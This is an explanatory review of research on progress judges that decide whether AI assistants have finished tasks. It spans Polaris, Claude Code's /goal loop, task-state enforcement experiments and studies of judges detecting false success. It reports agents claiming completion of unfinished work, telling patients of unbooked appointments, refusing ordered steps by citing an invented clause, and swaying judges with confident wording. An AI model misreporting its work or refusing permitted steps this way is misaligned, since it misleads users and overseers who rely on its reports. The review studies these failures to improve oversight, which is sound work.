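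Deleting an objective makes a wrong verdict harder to correct. If the specialist wrongly marks the question about chest pain as complete, the question disappears from the assistant's prompt, and the assistant may never ask it. Ticking the question off but keeping it on the list would at least give the assistant a chance to notice the mistake.

The paper is more concerned with the opposite error. The assistant might give plenty of advice about breakfast, lunch and dinner and be ready to move on, while the specialist still considers the diet review incomplete. If the assistant needed the specialist's agreement, the call would be stuck. The two models could settle the disagreement by writing out their reasoning, but that would take too long on a phone call. So the assistant decides when to move on, and the specialist only records that it has. The scripts are also divided into sections to make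 the specialist's job easier, so it only has to judge whether the assistant has moved from one section to another.

This solves the deadlock but loses much of the benefit of a second model, because "complete" now means little more than that the assistant has moved on. If the assistant skips the question about chest pain and starts the next section, the specialist will presumably record the transition anyway. The specialist still decides when to end the call. Mukherjee and colleagues call the mechanism highly effective at getting the assistant through its objectives, but their separate tests of specialists cover areas such as medication, laboratory results and nutrition, not the checklist, so it is hard to know how much the mechanism helped.

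Later versions of Polaris added more models. Mukherjee's *Polaris 2.0* reports over twenty support models and a memory that carries health goals from one call to the next. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* describes new models that re-check laboratory results, medications and escalations, and a new ability to resume dropped calls. Hippocratic AI says version 5.0 has 31 models plus a primary model with 700 billion parameters.

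The system now also checks some outcomes against outside records, which is a more useful change for progress tracking. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier in Polaris 4 that checks the scheduling system for the booking during the call and corrects any mismatch. The assistant told patients about appointments it had not booked in 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions without the verifier, and in 0.13% with it. Other models caught the remaining cases within minutes of the call, in time for staff to phone the patient back.

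Polaris 4 also fills in forms in two passes. During the call, a model identifies the scripted question being discussed and extracts an answer from the last few turns. After the call, a second pass reads the whole transcript, so it can find answers the patient gave before the question came up. A final step chooses between the two answers or leaves the field unresolved. For medication names, dates and other high-stakes fields, the assistant reads the value back, and the system records it only if the patient confirms it. Human reviewers had to correct fewer than 0.2% of fields in two audits, but they checked the final form. The record available during the call, when it could still affect the conversation, is probably less accurate.

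Hippocratic AI's figures are hard to compare across versions. Its page for Polaris 3.0 gives a scheduling error rate of 0.5%, while its *Polaris 5.0* lists "advanced scheduling" at 91.80% for version 4.0 and 99.44% for version 5.0. Unless scheduling became much worse between versions 3.0 and 4.0, these are different measures.

*S-Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), another early design, has a progress monitor that returns "success", "fail" or "ongoing" with a rationale whenever an agent playing Minecraft runs out of queued actions.

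### Sending the assistant back to work

In Polaris, the assistant decides when an objective is finished, whereas Claude Code's /goal command gives that decision to the judge. If a developer types /goal followed by "all tests in test/auth pass", that condition becomes the assistant's instruction and the first turn starts immediately, according to Anthropic. When the turn ends, the judge reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns one of three verdicts with a short reason.

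| Verdict | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | Starts another turn, with the reason as guidance |
| Met | Clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | Clears the goal and records a failure, with the reason |

The judge's reason gives the assistant guidance beyond a repeated order to continue. For example, "Two tests still fail because the session token has expired" gives the assistant somewhere to start, unlike a bare "not yet met". But a mistaken reason could lead the assistant to try to repair something that works.

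Errors in the three verdicts have different consequences. A wrong "not yet met" usually adds a turn. A wrong "met" returns unfinished work to the user with a record that the goal was achieved, and a wrong "impossible" ends work that might have succeeded. The "impossible" verdict is still worth having because, with only the other two, a judge facing a condition that nobody could satisfy would have to either keep the assistant working or pass work that doesn't meet the condition.

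The judge calls no tools, so the condition has to be something the assistant's output can demonstrate. The test example works because the assistant runs the tests and their results appear in the transcript. Anthropic recommends that the condition include a measurable end state, a stated way to prove it (such as "npm test exits 0") and any constraints on how to get there. Constraints need as much care as the end state. For example, if the condition says that no other test file may change, it helps to require the assistant to print a list of the test files it changed.

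The /goal command is a shortcut for a *Stop hook*, a check that runs whenever the assistant finishes a turn. A developer can also write a hook that runs a script instead of asking a model. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends deterministic criteria for such goals, such as the number of tests passed or a score threshold. One of its examples sets a goal of at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, and includes the instruction "stop after 5 tries".

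According to Anthropic, the assistant reports its progress against a turn or time limit, and the judge decides from that report whether the limit has been reached. Enforcement therefore depends on the judge's reading of the conversation, so someone who needs a firm cap on spending shouldn't rely on the limit alone.

If a test suite or helper agent is still running in the background when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the evaluation until a turn ends with nothing running. This avoids judging incomplete results, but a stuck process could block the goal indefinitely. After 30 minutes, Claude Code therefore lists the running tasks and prompts the assistant to read their output, keep waiting if they are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck. It repeats this check-in after another hour and then every two hours. If the user is away and the session is idle, it starts at most three check-ins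 before pausing them until the next message.

Claude Code also has a safeguard against the kind of deadlock that Polaris warns about. An assistant that treats its task as finished may keep answering the judge's objections without doing more work. If it goes several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the user. The goal remains set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next message.

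Tool use is only a rough sign of progress, though. An assistant that reran the same failing test every turn would apparently keep the loop going. Magentic-One's Orchestrator can better detect this because it checks each round whether the team is repeating itself, but unlike a count of tool calls, that check depends on a model's judgement.

Technical failures can end or pause the loop without any verdict on the work. Running out of credit clears the goal. If the server is overloaded, the loop retries automatically up to three times and then pauses. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the judge is right or how much more work gets finished because of it.

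### Showing, instructing or blocking

Polaris and /goal each combine a judge with a particular way of acting on its verdicts, so neither can show how much the way of acting matters. Zhang and colleagues isolate that effect in simulated procurement projects. Because a step in these projects counts as done only when an exact code appears, the experiment tests how an assistant uses information about a task's state, not how well a judge can infer that state from a conversation.

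Each project has between 5 and 18 steps and runs for 44 turns. Partway through, the user cancels one step and removes a prerequisite from another. Every project contains the same traps: two requests for steps whose prerequisites aren't finished, two new requests for steps already done, a status question about the cancelled step, and one genuine order to redo something.

Outside the assistant's prompt, a program called the *task-state machine* holds the state of the project, G = (V, E, σ, α):

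- V is the set of steps.
- E is the set of prerequisites, where the pair (u, v) means that step v requires step u.
- σ gives each step a status, which is to do, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again.

The program derives each step's status from what has happened, so neither the assistant nor the user can declare a step done. A step is cancelled if the user cancelled it, done if it has a verified execution, blocked if a prerequisite is unfinished, and otherwise to do.

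To carry out a step, the assistant writes a *receipt*, a line such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941" that serves as evidence of the execution. The receipt combines the step's completion code, which is listed in the project brief, with the work-order number from the current request. The code identifies the step. Each request has a new number, so the number distinguishes a new execution from an old receipt that the assistant is quoting.

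In this simulation, the only work is writing the line, so a receipt can't be false. A real assistant could write a plausible reference number without booking anything, so a real receipt has to come from the system that did the work. A smaller version of the experiment comes closer to this by giving the assistant tools that stamp the work order into a file.

Four conditions vary how strongly the state affects the assistant:

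- *Raw transcript.* The assistant has the brief and the conversation, and nothing else.
- *Checklist.* Every user message ends with an accurate list of all the steps and their statuses.
- *Directive.* The program adds one instruction about the requested step, for example that it is already done and the assistant should not redo it. The assistant can disobey.
- *Enforcement.* The assistant gets the same instruction, and the program also rejects any booking that the state rules out.

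The checklist has the best information because it comes from the simulator's perfect record. For directives and enforcement, a model has to extract the steps and prerequisites from the brief. Another model call, the *matcher*, works out which step each request refers to. The table shows the share of ten-step projects that the assistant completed without error, with 128 projects in each cell.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
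|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Without reasoning, an instruction about one step helped far more than an accurate list of all the steps. The order was the same when Qwen3-235B used tools, with figures of 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98. In a second set of projects, about releasing software, the figures were 0.48, 0.44, 0.78 and 0.93, so the checklist didn't help there. The checklist also used the most tokens. Each turn added a new copy of the list to the conversation, where it stayed, and this raised the assistant's token use by over a third. Directives and enforcement used no more tokens than the raw transcript, even with a generous allowance for the matcher.

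Two details make these differences less dramatic. First, a single mistake in 44 turns fails the whole project. Measured by individual turns, Qwen3-235B without reasoning was right 91% of the time with the raw transcript and 99.9% with enforcement. Second, the main scoring counts a booking whenever the assistant writes a current receipt line, even if the surrounding text is a refusal ("this step is cancelled, so I will not book ref..."). When Zhang and colleagues treated such lines as refusals, the first column became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The order stayed the same, but only the increase from the transcript to the checklist remained statistically significant.

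The 0.98 for enforcement measures whether the recorded state is correct, not whether the assistant learned to act correctly, because the enforcing program blocks the assistant's mistakes. A simple program that tried to book every request, with no understanding of the project, would score 0.99 under the same enforcement.

### Why an accurate checklist gets ignored

To find out why the assistant repeated finished work, Zhang and colleagues went back to 248 points where the user had asked again for a completed step. They kept the earlier conversation the same, changed one thing at a time and sampled new replies. With the raw transcript, Qwen3-235B booked the step again in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist to the user's message cut this to 10%, and adding the instruction not to redo the step cut it to 1%.

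In most of the repeated bookings that the researchers examined, the assistant never mentioned that the step was already done. It treated the request as a new order, checking that the prerequisites were complete but not whether the step still needed doing. When the researchers erased the assistant's own earlier booking from the conversation, the rate of repeated bookings rose to 79%. The assistant seems to have relied mainly on its own record of the booking, and less on a list that it didn't maintain.

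The smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, failed differently. It often wrote that the step was already done and that it would book nothing, then wrote the booking line anyway. When it used tools, it almost never repeated a step, so this failure may come from the text format.

Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the assistant's standing instructions, reduced the success of the directive condition from 0.84 to 0.39. Polaris also steers its assistant by changing the prompt, but that assistant was trained on a large set of prompts that changed in this way, perhaps thousands. An off-the-shelf model has not had this training, so copying Polaris with one may not work as well.

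The assistant completed more projects with a ledger it wrote itself than with an accurate checklist, but this finding also needs careful interpretation. The assistant marked steps in the ledger as done, cancelled or to do, and the program showed it the ledger each turn. Qwen3-235B completed 70% of the ten-step projects with the ledger and 55% with the accurate checklist. On 15-step projects with more prerequisites, it completed 79% with the ledger and 59% with the checklist.

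Zhang and colleagues suggest that an assistant follows a status more closely when it writes the status than when it reads one. That may be true, but most of the ledger's advantage disappears under the more lenient scoring, where it scores 0.81 versus 0.79 on the ten-step projects and 0.80 versus 0.77 on the larger ones. The assistant also didn't follow its own ledger very reliably. Of the 46 times it repeated a step on the turn when it was asked about that step, the ledger already marked the step as done in 44.

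In a comparison of two memory systems, one found the most similar past exchanges and quoted them word for word beside the new request, which raised success on the ten-step projects from 0.38 to 0.67. The other summarised past exchanges in prose, and success was 0.43, not significantly better than with no memory system. The assistant booked some finished steps again even when the summary named the step and gave its receipt number. To keep the assistant from repeating a finished subtask, the judge should probably quote the original confirmation as well as state that the subtask is complete.

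### What a wrong verdict costs

So far, the recorded state was nearly always right. A progress judge will make more mistakes, and two tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest what effects those mistakes would have.

In the first, they randomly corrupted the state behind the enforcement condition in 15-step projects. An average of 0.84 corruptions per project reduced success from 0.98 to 0.72, and an average of about two reduced it to 0.41. The kind of error made a large difference, as the table shows for projects with exactly one corruption.

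| Corruption | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| An unfinished step marked as done | 12 of 12 |
| A finished step no longer marked as done | 7 of 14 |
| A missing prerequisite | 0 of 16 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern has a clear cause. When the state wrongly shows a step as done, the assistant follows an instruction not to do it. The program has nothing to block, no error message appears, and the step never happens. This supports the advice to lean towards "incomplete" when in doubt, at least when the verdict controls what the assistant does.

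The second test reworded the user's requests, and the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to just under 98%. For instance, it matched "the major equipment acquisition" to the wrong equipment step. That small drop reduced success from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives and from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement. Success did not change significantly with the raw transcript or the checklist, and the assistant understood the new wording when it read the requests directly.

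With the reworded requests, directives from a model that was right 98% of the time did no better than the plain checklist, which scored 0.61. The matcher identifies requests and doesn't judge completion, but a progress judge that issues instructions would have the same problem. An occasional error does little harm if the assistant can weigh it against the conversation, but much more if the assistant simply obeys. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the program show its best guess at which step the user means, and ask when no step fits.

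Blocking an action can also create a false success. In the original version of the enforcement condition, the program reported a rejected booking to the assistant only on the next turn, after the user had read the assistant's reply. With Qwen3.6-35B on the larger projects, 70 of 86 rejected bookings looked like completed work to the user. A revised version reported the rejection within the same turn, before the assistant wrote its reply. None of the 89 rejections in that version looked like completed work, and the success rate was essentially unchanged. The scheduling verifier in Polaris 4 similarly lets the assistant correct itself while the patient is still on the line, which a check after the call can't do.

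### When enforcement isn't worth it

Reasoning before each reply removed much of the need for outside control. It raised Qwen3-235B's success with the raw transcript from 0.38 to 0.80, and the difference between directives and enforcement was no longer significant. Enforcement had no advantage on the larger projects, where the four conditions scored 0.63, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.93.

This improvement depended on one sentence in the brief, which said that each step is performed once and that the assistant should not repeat a finished step unless the user orders a redo. Under an earlier brief without that sentence, Qwen3-235B scored 0.27 without reasoning and 0.29 with reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, completed 16 of 32 projects with reasoning when the sentence was missing and all 32 when it was included. Current models may therefore need less policing than these results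 suggest, as long as they are told the rules.

With reasoning, the assistant also made a new kind of error. It sometimes refused to carry out a step even after being told to, and in nine cases it cited a nonexistent clause about the project being terminated. A program that blocks forbidden actions can't force the assistant to take a permitted one. The judge in /goal, by contrast, can start another turn when something remains undone, but it can't prevent a bad action during that turn.

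Two outside benchmarks show where blocking helps. The first is the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an assistant handles customers' requests under an airline's rules and can change bookings. The program enforced conditions taken from the airline's policy. Qwen3-235B's success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.39 to 0.54 (the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4 to 26 percentage points), and the share of conversations with a wrongful change to the records fell from 54% to 35%. Most of the gain in success didn't require blocking. The rate was 0.52 when the program only showed the assistant the state, and 0.49 when it gave a notice that the assistant could override. Qwen3.6-35B rarely attempted changes that the program would have blocked, and enforcement made no difference to its results.

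The order reverses on the second benchmark, PM-Bench, which tests prospective memory (remembering to do something when the right moment comes). Over a simulated week, the assistant has to recognise from free text that an earlier intention is now due. Qwen3-235B did best when it was only shown the record, scoring 0.77, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for directives and enforcement. For Qwen3.6-35B, the checklist and directives both reached 0.72, but a version that blocked every action the matcher classified as not yet due scored 0.55, below the 0.63 of the raw transcript. It blocked about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

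When a progress judge reads a conversation without tool results, it has to interpret what somebody wrote, as a model does in PM-Bench. Its verdict is better used as advice that the assistant can question. Blocking an action makes more sense when a record shows whether a step is done, as receipts do in the procurement projects. For example, a second payment could be blocked when the payment system already has a record of the first.

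## Can a judge tell finished work from work that is only claimed?

A judge can usually recognise a failure that the assistant admits. It struggles much more with a false success, a claim of completion that the environment state contradicts. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) gives an example from a simulated shop. A customer wants to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple v-neck in size small. The assistant gets 12 of 13 tool calls right, leaves one order unmodified, and reports that both modifications are complete. A judge that can see the customer's goal and all the tool calls gives the conversation 7 out of 7.

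Two studies from 2026 measured how well judges tell finished work from work that is only claimed, and their results seem to disagree. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges and found that none was much better than guessing at identifying false successes. Bodhwani and colleagues found that conversations their judge accepted had failed half as often as conversations overall. Both studies used τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues tested enforcement. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kinds of failure each study included.

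### How common is false success?

τ²-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in, so its score mostly doesn't depend on what the assistant said. Advani took 9,876 conversations from the benchmark's public leaderboard, with assistants from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 had failed.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failure with only claims counted as a false success, one with only admissions as an *honest failure*, and the rest as ambiguous.

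| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The rule is crude, but a human reader agreed with it on 91.5% of 200 failures. GPT-5 agreed with the human less often (83.5%). The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked, instead of checks on whether it had.

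In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the customer can act too. In this *dual-control* setting, the assistant helps a simulated customer troubleshoot a device, and the customer can check the result independently. An assistant may find it harder to claim a repair when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

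In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, agents write code and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so their claims can be read without interpreting prose. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 75.8%. That figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from only two of the four agent designs. Advani left out the other two because they recorded success whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

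Agents also overstate other kinds of work. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents doing computer-aided design claimed to be done on 153 of 156 attempts, and about 64% of the claims were right. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but had pushed the work to a branch that the requested pull request didn't track.

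*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a possible reason, but doesn't test it. Harder tasks take more effort to finish, while claiming to have finished them still takes little. Advani's AppWorld results don't fit this very neatly, since false successes made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

Admissions of failure are more trustworthy than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. It found nine reports that conflicted with the records, all of which claimed completion, and no conflicts among the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. A progress judge can therefore usually believe an assistant that reports a failure.

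### How well did judges detect it?

Advani gave five judges a sample of about 300 τ²-bench conversations. Each judge decided whether the task was complete and stated its confidence, under six conditions:

- *Full conversation.* The judge reads all the messages, tool calls and results.
- *No closing.* The assistant's last message is missing.
- *Checklist.* The judge must first check five criteria, such as whether any tool returned an error.
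- *Tools only.* The judge sees the user's requests and the tool activity, without the assistant's prose.
- *Step by step.* The judge works through every turn before deciding.
- *Task specification.* The judge also gets the benchmark's own account of the task, including the expected actions and the evaluation criteria.

The table shows how well each judge separated false successes from real successes, measured by AUROC.

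| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tools only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Step by step | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

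Each figure comes from about 200 conversations, so chance could move it by roughly 0.08 in either direction. The table therefore can't show which prompt is best. Even the highest of the 28 results, 0.640, is poor, and it probably overstates the judge's performance a little.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where judges given a task specification listing the expected actions could barely tell whether the assistant had carried them out. Advani compares Sonnet's score when given the specification (0.632) with its score without the closing message (0.640), and concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. The fairer comparison is with the full conversation, where Sonnet scored 0.576. By that comparison, the specification may have helped Sonnet and GPT-4o slightly but did not help Llama.

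### Is confident language to blame?

Advani argues that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. All the conversations compared had failed, but three of the judges rated failure as more likely when the assistant admitted it than when the assistant claimed success, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that an admission helps a judge recognize failure. It is weaker evidence that a confident claim misleads a judge, because the two groups of conversations may also differ in what the assistant did.

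A small experiment tests the claim more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to say the task had succeeded, while leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%), so confident wording can evidently sway a judge, though it usually didn't here.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomised whether judges of coding tasks saw the agent's final message. Showing it did not make them accept more failed patches. Those judges could examine the patch itself. In customer service, the record of the work may be a few lines of tool output in a long conversation, so the assistant's wording could influence the judge more.

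The AppWorld result doesn't show that judges can't recognise unfinished work, because the test compared false successes with honest failures, and both groups had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "not complete" every time and scored about 0.5. Three judges read lists of API calls, and the best score was 0.537, from GPT-4o after a reminder that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani concludes that the judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of completion. Sonnet's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more informative, because they mean that it found the false successes more convincing than the honest failures.

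### Can a simple classifier do better?

Advani also trained classifiers on how often words and pairs of words occur, with extra weight for rarer ones. One of these reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks not in its training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, where the features were API calls instead of words, the AUROC was 0.95. The τ²-bench classifier took about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge took four seconds.

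If a team reviews the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, it finds 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. Half of the conversations the classifier flags are false alarms.

These two recall figures aren't comparable, though, because they seem to come from different mixtures of conversations. When the classifier flagged 10 conversations in every 100, five were false successes. If those five are 72% of all false successes, there were about seven in every 100 conversations. The same calculation for the judge, whose precision was 58%, gives about 45 in every 100. Flagging 10 conversations could then find at most 22% of the false successes, so the judge's 13% recall is better than it looks.

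If both methods were tested on the classifier's mixture and their scores had bell-shaped distributions, a rough estimate is that a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 would find about 20% of the false successes and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would find about 45%. The reported 72% fits the classifier's AUROC of 0.94, which it scored when the same tasks could appear in both the training and the test data. On new tasks, the classifier's advantage is probably closer to twofold than fivefold.

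The way the labels were made may also inflate the classifier's score. Advani identified false successes by phrases such as "has been" and "successfully", which are among the classifier's strongest features. Removing its top 30 features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.92. These results suggest the overlap matters little, but the first test used the easier split with shared tasks, and the second probably did too. On AppWorld, the labels and features share no text, but the classifier only predicts whether a failing agent will record "success", which can be read directly from the status field.

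Moving a classifier to a new domain is also a practical problem. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest version's score recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

The performance of a text-based detector can even depend on who is talking to the assistant. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored runs by how much their wording differed from that of successful runs. When a different model played the customer, the AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547. A team would need labelled failures from its own product and users before relying on a classifier like Advani's. Advani recommends the classifier only for choosing which conversations people should review.

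### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

A company may also use a judge before releasing a new version of an assistant, by having the assistant talk to simulated customers and letting the judge score the conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this practice on 25 configurations of 14 models from six providers, using about 3,700 conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench.

Three people also rated 150 conversations, seeing only what a customer would see. They gave 40 conversations at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed. In the whole sample, 57.3% had failed, so a high satisfaction rating did not help predict the outcome. Ratings of respect, clarity and helpfulness were no more useful.

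People were asked to rate how well served they felt, not whether the tasks were complete, so this doesn't show that they are bad at judging completion. The sample also included assistants that the researchers had deliberately weakened. One of these had to stop after a few steps and completed no tasks, yet its average rating was 4.6 out of 7. With only 40 satisfied conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be from about 42% to 72%.

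Users sometimes rate a conversation highly even when the work is wrong. In a set of mathematics tutoring sessions, 12 of the 31 that users rated at least 8 out of 10 had reached a wrong answer. One user gave 10 out of 10 to a session in which the tutor correctly worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then congratulated the student on a total of 165, when the correct total was 330. *ToolTurns* similarly found that scores for dialogue quality ranked models quite differently from scores for task completion, with a correlation of only 0.23. A progress judge shouldn't treat a user's "thanks, that's everything" as evidence that a subtask is complete.

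Two kinds of LLM judge then scored the main set of conversations. One played an ordinary shopper, saw only the spoken words and rated how the conversation felt. The other played an operations supervisor, saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored whether the assistant had followed policy and resolved the task.

| Rater | Failures among accepted conversations | Failures among all conversations | AUROC |
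|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The supervisor is clearly useful, but the 20% error rate depends on the sample. On the human panel's sample, which contained more failures, the same judge accepted 63 conversations, and 30 of them (47.6%) had failed.

### Choosing between similar assistants

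The supervisor judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the 25 configurations in almost the same order as the benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was high partly because the configurations' success rates varied widely, from 28% to 87%.

When two configurations had success rates less than 10 percentage points apart, the judge preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs (27 of 87). For pairs further apart, it did so in 0.9%. Picking at random would be wrong half the time, so the judge was still somewhat useful on close pairs, but the 95% confidence interval for the 31% runs from 12% to 50%. Averaging four judges gave the same 31%, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

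Bodhwani and colleagues also report self-preference. Opus 4.8 gave all the assistants higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude assistants on the seven-point scale. This difference can't show which judge is biased, since GPT-5.5 marking Claude assistants down would produce the same number. The two judges still ranked the configurations similarly, but 0.75 points could lift a conversation over a fixed pass mark, which matters more for a progress judge than the ranking.

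### Why the two studies differ

The different comparison classes could account for the whole gap between an AUROC of at most 0.64 and one of 0.73. Advani compared false successes with real successes and left out honest failures, while Bodhwani and colleagues included every failure. When failures fall into two groups, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. If half of the failures are false successes and a judge scores 0.60 on them, it needs only 0.86 on the other half to reach 0.73 overall. That is plausible, because Advani's judges found honest failures much easier to recognise. Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how many of their failures were false successes, so nobody can yet do this calculation with real figures.

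Taking the labels from closing messages also selects failures in which the assistant made a confident claim and admitted nothing. Users most need a judge to catch these failures, but a score on them shouldn't be read as a score on failures in general.

Advani's assistants also came from eight frontier families, whereas the other study included models as small as Ministral-3B. Li found that judges accept more failed patches from stronger coding agents, even on the same tasks, so including weak assistants may have made failures easier to spot. It also makes the 0.73 harder to interpret, because a judge can get part of that score by recognising a weak assistant without noticing what went wrong in a particular conversation.

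Newer judges are a less convincing explanation. Bodhwani and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5, Advani's best judge, and it ranked the assistants almost as well as Opus 4.8 did (0.92 against 0.94). No published AUROC figures compare the two judges directly on single conversations.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not on its capability. But their shopper and supervisor judges saw different evidence and also answered different questions, so the comparison can't show which difference affected reliability. Advani's judges also saw tool calls, with little benefit.

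In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) separately varied the evidence given to the judge and the question put to it. Mohammadi took correct runs of an artificial support desk and introduced one fault into each, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. A model with 14 billion parameters judged both versions. For faults that left the final reply unchanged, the table shows the share of faulty runs the model flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged.

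| What the judge saw | What it had to judge | Difference in flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | The reply | 0 |
| Every step | The reply | +0.69 |
| Every step | Each step | +1.00 |

The zero is inevitable because the judge saw identical text in both versions. The other two rows show that evidence matters a great deal, and that the question matters too. But the same judge did badly when the fault was an invented promise in the reply. Even when it was told to check each step, the difference was only +0.18. It checked the assistant's actions against the rules but rarely checked the reply against the actions. That failure is closer to false success, and may explain why step-by-step instructions helped so little in Advani's study.

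### Do current models do better?

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports the closest test with a recent model. It covers 2,160 conversations from the same two domains of τ²-bench. Im and one other person labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of those 120, the assistant had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules.

| Judge | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
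|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58% | 0 | 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is better than the older models, and its errors are more balanced. It wrongly passed about 13% of conversations and wrongly failed another 13%. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark had failed. When it judged a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy. When given the airline's or shop's policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but rejected most of the correct work.

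Strictly, the forbidden changes aren't false successes, because the assistant did cancel the booking it said it had cancelled. If the completion condition is "the booking is cancelled", a progress judge should mark the subtask complete. For a rule violation to count as failure, the condition also has to require the assistant to follow the rules.

The benchmark's scores matched Im's human labels of task correctness in only 82% of cases, so some of the judges' apparent errors in the two main studies may be errors in the benchmark. In Li's tests on the original τ-bench, one judge ranked two assistants in the opposite order to the benchmark because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores.

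On coding tasks, newer judges still accept a lot of failed work. Li showed judges a bug report and a proposed patch, without running the tests. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed patches, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. GPT-6 Sol also rejected 22% of the working patches, compared with 13% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so part of the improvement is greater strictness. GPT-6 Sol's false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent, and it tended to rise with the agent's ability. A better judge could therefore miss as large a share of the failures as before if the assistant has improved too.

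The best recent results come from judges that can look for evidence. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer tasks. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it worked as an agent instead of answering a single prompt, though the benefit varied between models. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, a verifier running on GPT-5.6 Sol checked 2,586 criteria across 100 finished runs. It wrongly passed 21 criteria and wrongly failed 44, and cost about $3 per run.

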